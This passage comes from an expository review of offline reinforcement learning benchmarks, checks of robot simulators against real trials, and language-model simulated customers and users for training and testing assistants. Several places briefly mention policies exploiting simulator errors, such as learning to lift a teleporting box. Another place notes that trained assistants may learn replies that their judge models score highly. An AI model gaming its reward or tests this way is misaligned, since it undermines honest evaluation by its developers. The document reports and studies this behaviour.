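|---|---|---|---|
| Controller already running | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Imitation | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 6.08 | 6.10 | 5.85 |
| MOPO | 7.69 | 8.13 | 7.88 |

Two ranks must differ by about 1.9 to be statistically distinguishable. With real trials, CQL was the only one of the six offline methods that was clearly better than imitation. Across all six, the learned policy failed to beat imitation in 152 of 312 comparisons. Without real trials, even CQL lost its advantage. Selection based on estimates had produced worse versions of the competing policies, while the controller hadn't improved. The estimates failed especially when many of the candidates were very poor.

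Offline methods also improved less on their data in NeoRL than in D4RL. With medium Walker2D data, CQL beat the policy that collected the data by 63.7 points in D4RL but by only 14.3 in NeoRL. On Hopper, the gain fell from 54.6 to 22.5. Qin and colleagues found a smaller gain in NeoRL in 10 of 12 such comparisons. MOPO was an exception on HalfCheetah, where its gain rose from 6.1 to 16.3. The two benchmarks' datasets differ in other ways too, and the D4RL scores come from earlier papers, so the narrower data may not explain the whole difference.

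More data of the same kind didn't always help. Most methods improved when the number of sequences rose from 100 to 1,000, but only three of seven improved with 10,000. Extra records of the same controller add little coverage.

### NeoRL-2: delays, wind and a speed limit

After using offline learning in more industries, some of the same researchers added further difficulties in *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Each of its seven tasks has its own simulator for testing, but the learner gets only the data.

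In two tasks, actions have delayed effects. In the first, a controller adjusts a gate at one end of a 100-metre water pipe, and the flow at the other end responds 25 steps later. The observation includes the flows and actions of the last 25 steps, so the learner has the information it needs but must work out which action caused which change. The second is insulin dosing for a simulated diabetic patient, where the delay varies and meals come at random.

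In other tasks, outside conditions change. Wind pushes a landing rocket off course, and Hopper runs on ground whose friction differs from run to run. The observation includes both the wind and the friction. Another task uses data from a PID controller that pushes two blocks joined by springs. In the fusion task, the learner has 2,000 steps of data about a reactor. The test environment for this task is a neural network trained on data from a real device, so a policy could score well by exploiting the network's errors.

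The last task gives HalfCheetah a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second and a penalty of 100 for exceeding it. The expert in D4RL runs at about 12 metres per second. All 18 recorded runs stay below the limit, so faster always looks better in the data, and the penalty never appears.

Gao and colleagues tested nine methods. The table compares some of them with the average score of the recorded runs.

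| Task | Recorded runs | Imitation | TD3-BC | CQL | MOPO | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipe | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 81.1 | −26.3 | 82.0 |
| Insulin | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 11.0 | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| Rocket | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 74.3 | −27.7 | 79.7 |
| Hopper, varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 33.0 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Blocks and springs | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 78.7 |
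| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 55.9 | −11.6 | 59.6 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 23.7 | 71.2 |

The eight methods other than imitation beat the recorded runs in 28 of 56 comparisons. TD3-BC did so on six of the seven tasks, but by more than 5 points on only two. No method reached 95, the score at which Gao and colleagues would count a task as solved. Even these scores come from settings that the researchers chose by testing the policies in the simulator.

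The methods that train in a learned model were the least reliable. Three runs of MOPO on the water pipe task had a standard error of 93 points. RAMBO, another of these methods, averaged −422 on the speed limit task, worse than acting at random. No method beat the recorded runs on that task, and the methods that stayed close to the data came nearest. Staying close helped there because the danger lay just outside the recorded data. On the water pipe task, TD3-BC and CQL could depart from the old policy and gain about 12 points.

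Gao and colleagues suggest methods with memory to handle delays and methods designed for safety constraints, but they note that many of the safety methods learn from examples of unsafe behaviour. A well-run plant's records lack such examples.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the four benchmarks isolates hidden confounding. A clean test would need two datasets that omit the same reading and have the same mix of actions, where that reading influenced the choice of action in only one of them. In the earlier example with two treatments, the test would compare the confounded records with records from a hospital that gave the strong treatment to a random third of its patients instead of the frail third.

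For a robot, researchers could train an imitator of the original policy using only the readings that the learner will get, and then record the imitator's behavior. It would choose roughly the same actions in each visible situation, but its choices would not depend on anything hidden from the learner. Linial and colleagues recorded similar datasets from agents without the vertical velocity, but those agents learned separately and may have run in a different way.

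Ordinary feedback control can also cause confounding, and Gao and colleagues warn that a learner may infer false relationships as a result. Suppose a PID controller heats a room with a draught that nobody measures. The controller turns the heater up when the draught is strong, so the records show that heater output is highest when the room is cold. A naive learner could conclude that heating makes the room colder. The NeoRL-2 task with blocks and springs doesn't test for this kind of confounding, because its observations include the positions and speeds of both blocks, and no unrecorded force acts on them.

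The table lists the errors that each benchmark tests separately.

| Error | B4MRL | ODRL | NeoRL | NeoRL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow or scarce data | no | scarce target data | yes | yes |
| Wrong dynamics in the simulator | gravity, friction | gravity, friction, body, maze | no | no |
| Noisy or missing simulator readings | yes | no | no | no |
| Noisy actions in the simulator | yes | no | no | no |
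| Delayed effects | no | no | mixed with other difficulties | yes |
| Recorded outside conditions that vary | no | no | no | yes |
| Safety limit that the data never cross | no | no | no | yes |
| Choosing a policy without trials | no | no | yes | no |
| Hidden confounding, apart from missing readings | no | no | no | no |
| Wrong actions in the records | no | no | no | no |
| Different sets of actions in the simulator and reality | no | no | no | no |
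| Several simulator errors at once | no | no | no | no |
| Performance on a physical system | no | no | no | no |

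## Checking simulators against real outcomes

The simulator of the Darmstadt heating plant predicted the learned policy's energy efficiency almost exactly but underestimated that of the old rules, so it wrongly ranked the learned policy above them. A simulator can also be far off on every policy's success rate and still rank the policies correctly. Choosing between two policies mainly requires the right ranking, but deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use at all requires an accurate estimate of its success rate.

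Researchers check both by running the same policies in the simulator and in reality. Most of these comparisons use robot arms with vision-language-action policies.

### Order and level on one task

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) tested three such policies on stacking dishes: NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. In this task, the arm has to put a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl.

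| Policy | Real success, % | Simulated success, % |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 40 | 0 |
| π0 | 100 | 34 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 64 |

The *Pearson correlation* $r$ measures how close the pairs of results come to a straight line. With $x_i$ for policy $i$'s real success rate, $y_i$ for its simulated one, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

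The real rates average 80 and deviate from that mean by −40, 20 and 20. The simulated rates average 32.7 and deviate by −32.7, 1.3 and 31.3. The products of these deviations add up to 1,960, and dividing that sum by $\sqrt{2400 \times 2051} \approx 2218$ gives $r = 0.88$, compared with 1 if the points lay exactly on an upward-sloping line.

The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how much the simulator's ranking errors could cost. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages over the $N$ policies:

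$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j \; |x_i-x_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\}$$

The rates are usually written as fractions. Here the MMRV is 0, because GR00T N1.6 comes last in both columns and the other two policies are equally good in reality. If GR00T N1.6 had succeeded in 50% of simulated trials, the simulator would have ranked it above π0, which is 60 points better in reality. GR00T N1.6 and π0 would then each contribute 0.6 and π0.5 would contribute 0, so the average, which is the MMRV, would be 0.4.

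Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate, since halving every rate would leave both measures unchanged. The simulated rates here are 47 points too low on average. Someone relying on them to find a policy with 90% reliability would have rejected two policies that never failed in real trials. If they only wanted the best of the three, they would have correctly avoided GR00T N1.6, but might have paid extra for π0.5 over π0 because of a difference that the real trials don't show.

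A correlation over three policies is also weak evidence. If the simulated and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed, $r$ would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time. The correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose a simulator reports each policy's real success rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then $r$ is about 0.98 if the real rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only about 0.71 if theirs is 5 points. A high correlation over a mix of weak and strong policies therefore doesn't mean that the simulator is accurate enough for choosing between two good ones.

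### Simulators built from video of real scenes

Hand-built benchmarks can fail to distinguish good policies from poor ones. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the policies tested scored between 90 and 95% on the LIBERO benchmark, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. *PolaRiS* instead uses simulated copies of particular rooms. A user films a scene for two to five minutes, and software uses a technique called Gaussian splatting to turn the video into thousands of small coloured discs that reproduce the view from any angle. A conventional physics simulator calculates how the robot and the objects move.

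They made simulated copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times in every real scene and 50 times in its copy, scoring how much of the task it completed. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a much broader benchmark that tests policies on real robots.

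To get these results, Jain and colleagues first had to train the policies briefly, for 1,000 steps, on a mix of 90% real data and 10% simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this training, the correlation between simulated and real performance was too low to rank the policies accurately, and with too much of it, the correlation fell again. The simulated score therefore measures a slightly altered version of the policy.

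Jain and colleagues also tested where the remaining error came from. When they gave one policy simulated images while a real robot carried out its actions, the policy's performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. It did not fall when they used real images and simulated movement. For these tasks with rigid objects, the simulated images evidently caused more of the error than the simulated physics. They warn that soft objects and complex contact are still hard to simulate, and they don't consider their method a replacement for real tests.

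SimFoundry needs no such training. It builds a scene from one video and uses an AI model to estimate properties such as each object's mass and friction. Ranawaka and colleagues compared three to five policies on each of seven tasks. Each policy had 25 real trials per task, so one trial changes its success rate by 4 percentage points, and a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. The last column below is calculated from their success rates.

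| Task | Policies | $r$ | MMRV | Average simulated minus real rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 3 | 0.88 | 0 | −47 |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 3 | 0.92 | 0 | −39 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.91 | 0.067 | −21 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 0.96 | 0.016 | +5 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 0.91 | 0.016 | −15 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.008 | −2 |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.81 | 0.016 | +8 |

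The simulated rankings were good on all seven tasks, but the simulated success rates were close to the real ones on only some. The top three tasks have several steps, and the policies had trained on 50 real demonstrations of each. On these tasks, the simulated success rates were on average 36 percentage points too low. On the other four, which the policies attempted without extra training, the simulated rates were typically off by about 9 points in either direction.

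The trash task shows that a high correlation can depend on very few simulated successes. The real success rates were 0, 20 and 48%, and the simulated rates were 0, 0 and 4%. The correlation of 0.91 depends on the 4%, which would be a single success in 25 trials. Without that success, all three simulated rates would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

For the three harder tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues also started the simulation with the first steps already done, for example with the drawer open. This raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 and brought most of the simulated success rates closer to the real ones. But it compares part of a task in simulation with the whole task in reality, so similar success rates are partly a coincidence. With the drawer already open, π0.5 stored the marker in 76% of simulated trials, compared with 60% of real trials that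 began with the drawer closed.

Ranawaka and colleagues also rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS, where the correlation averaged only about 0.31 over the six tasks for which they could calculate it. On the cup task, GR00T N1.6 had the lowest real success rate of the five policies (68%) but the highest in PolaRiS (76%). Ranawaka and colleagues left out the brief training on simulated images that Jain and colleagues recommend, because they wanted to test the policies unchanged. Their result is a fair warning about using PolaRiS without that training, but it doesn't test the recommended method.

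### Simulators that predict video

Filming and rebuilding a scene requires access to it, while a video world model needs only a starting image. But the open model that Jain and colleagues tried often hallucinated when the robot touched something, and its ranking errors gave a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.22.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *RoboWorld*. They trained a video model partly on its own imperfect predictions to make it more robust to them over long sequences. Starting from the first images of real RoboArena trials, they ran eight policies in the predicted video for 30 seconds at a time and used a language model that can read images to score 4,186 of these attempts. The average scores correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard at 0.989.

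The *Spearman correlation*, which compares ranks instead of scores, was 0.970. The ranking was therefore almost perfect, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight policies with no ties gives 0.976. The correlation fell to 0.922 when the judge recorded only success or failure. Jeon and colleagues had the judge give 0 to 5 points for progress, including progress made before the video went wrong, because an object that vanishes from the video can turn a competent attempt into a failure.

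These are averages over many scenes and tasks, and the correlation was lower with fewer trials, so the model may not be able to predict which policy will do best in one particular kitchen. The correlation also does not show that a policy that succeeds in half of the videos will succeed in half of real trials.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to put the robot in places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these simulated scenes correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could assess policies before deployment in such places. But nobody tested the policies on real robots there, so the true ranking is unknown. A video model that failed to simulate any of the ways a spacecraft differs from an ordinary setting would also reproduce the ordinary ranking.

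### Policies that trained in the simulator

The policies in these tests had learned mainly from real rob
data. Except for the brief training in PolaRiS, they were not adapted to the simulator, so they had little opportunity to exploit its errors. The correlations may not hold for a policy optimized in the simulator used to test it.

We can check this using other experiments in SimFoundry, in which Ranawaka and colleagues trained versions of π0 and π0.5 on simulated demonstrations, real demonstrations, or both. Each cell gives the simulated success rate, then the real one, in per cent.

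| Task and starting policy | Simulated demonstrations | Real demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes, π0 | 92 / 96 | 34 / 100 | 76 / 100 |
| Stack dishes, π0.5 | 88 / 96 | 64 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Store marker, π0 | 16 / 4 | 4 / 48 | 40 / 80 |
| Store marker, π0.5 | 60 / 20 | 20 / 60 | 60 / 92 |
| Throw away trash, π0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 36 / 76 |
| Throw away trash, π0.5 | 48 / 20 | 4 / 48 | 60 / 96 |

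In five of the six rows, the policy trained on simulated demonstrations did better in the simulator but worse in reality than the one trained on real demonstrations. In the other row, the two tied at zero in the simulator. For the marker task, the correlation was 0.92 and the MMRV was 0 when all three policies had trained on real demonstrations. With the same simulator, the correlation is −0.35 and the MMRV is 0.42 among the four policies in the table that trained on only one source.

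Each policy may have done best with the kind of images it had learned from, so this reversal doesn't prove that the policies exploited errors in the physics. They also learned by imitation rather than by maximizing simulated success, although Ranawaka and colleagues used simulated success to decide which checkpoints to try on the real robot. Reinforcement learning would be more likely to exploit the simulator's errors, as it did with the policies that learned to lift a teleporting box.

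A simulated score can also become uninformative near 100%. Ranawaka and colleagues trained four policies to throw away trash with a two-armed robot, using 0, 1, 3 or 9 simulated variants of the original objects. All four succeeded in 97 or 98% of simulated trials, but their success rates in real trials were 0, 9, 45 and 28%, respectively. Simulated and real success rates can also be close. A policy trained only in simulation to put a pot on a stove succeeded in 85% of simulated trials and 91% of real ones.

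On the two harder tasks, hybrid training on real and simulated demonstrations gave real success rates of 76 to 96% (last column of the table), far above training on either source alone. Adding simulated demonstrations helped even for π0 on the trash task, where training on them alone had produced a policy that never succeeded. A simulator can therefore be a useful source of training data even when its scores are a poor basis for comparing the resulting policies.

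### Simulated customers

Some policies interact with people, whose reactions a physics engine cannot simulate. Developers of AI customer service agents often use a language model to play the customer. In the benchmark τ-bench, for example, the simulated customer asks an agent to change a flight or return a purchase. An automatic check then compares the company's database with the expected result.

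Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. At Carnegie Mellon University, they recruited 451 participants for 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task. Each participant read a customer's situation and goals, played that customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and rated the conversation. Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same agent.

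The participants wrote less and gave information more slowly. They used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier needed eight turns and at one point could not identify the order, while GPT-4o gave the details in full sentences and finished in three turns. When something went wrong, people tended to become blunt or repeat themselves, while the models more often apologized or suggested another solution.

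These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as high as 77.8%. It did worse than with people when paired with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

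The models' judgments differed from people's too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did on a three-level scale, though it judged task completion slightly more strictly. The automatic check's results also often differed from participants' judgments. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some tasks have more than one valid solution, but the check uses a fixed expected result. Participants could also have missed an error in the database.

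### What the User-Sim Index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine the differences into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each behaviour, with a frequency of $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

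For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives $100 \times 2(15.3)/(49.0+15.3) = 48$. Another part measures how closely the model's ratings match people's. The last part is based on *outcome error*, which is the difference between the agent's success rates with the model and with people, calculated for each group of similarly difficult tasks and then averaged across groups. The index is the mean of all six parts, with the last scored as $100 \times (1 - \text{outcome error})$.

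| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Outcome error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

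The top row compares the three groups of participants with each other, which shows how well a simulator could realistically do. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. But for a developer who only wants to predict the agent's success rate, the relevant measure is the outcome error, where GPT-4o did better than DeepSeek-V3.1 and almost as well as another group of people. GPT-4o's style was much less like a person's, so how closely a simulator resembles customers is partly separate from how well it predicts outcomes.

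Asking a model to behave more like a person did not work in a small test. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, and tried it on 50 tasks. The instructions reduced its excessive politeness, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its outcome error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

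The study has several limits. The participants all lived in the United States and were paid to play customers. They had no money or travel plans at stake, so real customers may be more impatient or more persistent. A language model also screened out conversations that it classified as poorly role-played, and in a check on 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some τ-bench tasks and expected results have known faults, which affect the absolute success rates, although people and models faced the same faults. Models released since the study need their own comparison because, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

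Participants also talked to only one agent, so the study shows that simulated customers can inflate an agent's success rate, but not whether they would rank several agents correctly. If simulation raised every agent's success rate by the same 14 points, a developer could still choose the best one. But an agent that copes badly with vague or annoyed customers would probably gain more than one that copes well, which could reverse their order. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

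### Do better simulated users produce better assistants?

Developers also train assistants with simulated users, so the assistants are optimized against the simulator, which was not the case in most of the robot tests. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters to real users.

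They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, each with a different simulated user. Only the simulated user differed between copies. Each simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise, that the assistant could infer only from the conversation. Two other language models were given the goal and scored each conversation, and these scores were the reward.

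The simplest simulated user was a larger Qwen2.5 model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with both simulators and with 283 people. Each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

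| Tested with | Initial assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user, score out of 100 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user, score out of 100 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People, % preferring it to the initial assistant | – | 50.6 | 58.1 |

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulated user raised its score with that simulated user by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for it over the initial assistant (the 95% interval for its win rate was 46.5 to 54.9%). People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the initial assistant (54.3 to 61.8%), and chose it over the assistant trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

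Testing with the role-playing user could not have revealed this difference, because the two trained assistants scored almost the same with it. Testing with the fine-tuned user did reveal it. This suggests an easy check before a trial with people: test the assistant with a simulator that it did not train with. The check is imperfect, because even with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with role-play scored 12 points higher than the initial one, an improvement that people did not notice. Some of the discrepancy may be because the simulated tests covered many kinds of conversation, while the study with people covered only writing. The language models that scored the conversations had also supplied the reward in training, so the assistants may have learned to produce responses that those particular models score highly.

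Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing user more realistic. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, with language models as judges. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the initial assistant 55.4% of the time. Opening each conversation with a real person's message raised this win rate to 59.9%, and instructions such as to be impatient raised it to 61.3%. Training with the fine-tuned user raised it to 68.4%. A more capable role-playing model did not significantly improve the result, but a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters instead of 14 billion raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned users because its requests come from the same source as their training data, though from different conversations.

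The benefit was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. A mathematical problem usually has a correct answer however the user behaves, whereas the quality of a piece of writing depends on what the user wants and how they react to a draft. Suh and colleagues did not test large commercial assistants, or agents that use tools as in τ-bench. Their fine-tuned simulated user was trained on conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024. People may react differently to a more capable assistant, and the assistant changes during training, so a simulator that was realistic at the start can become less so.
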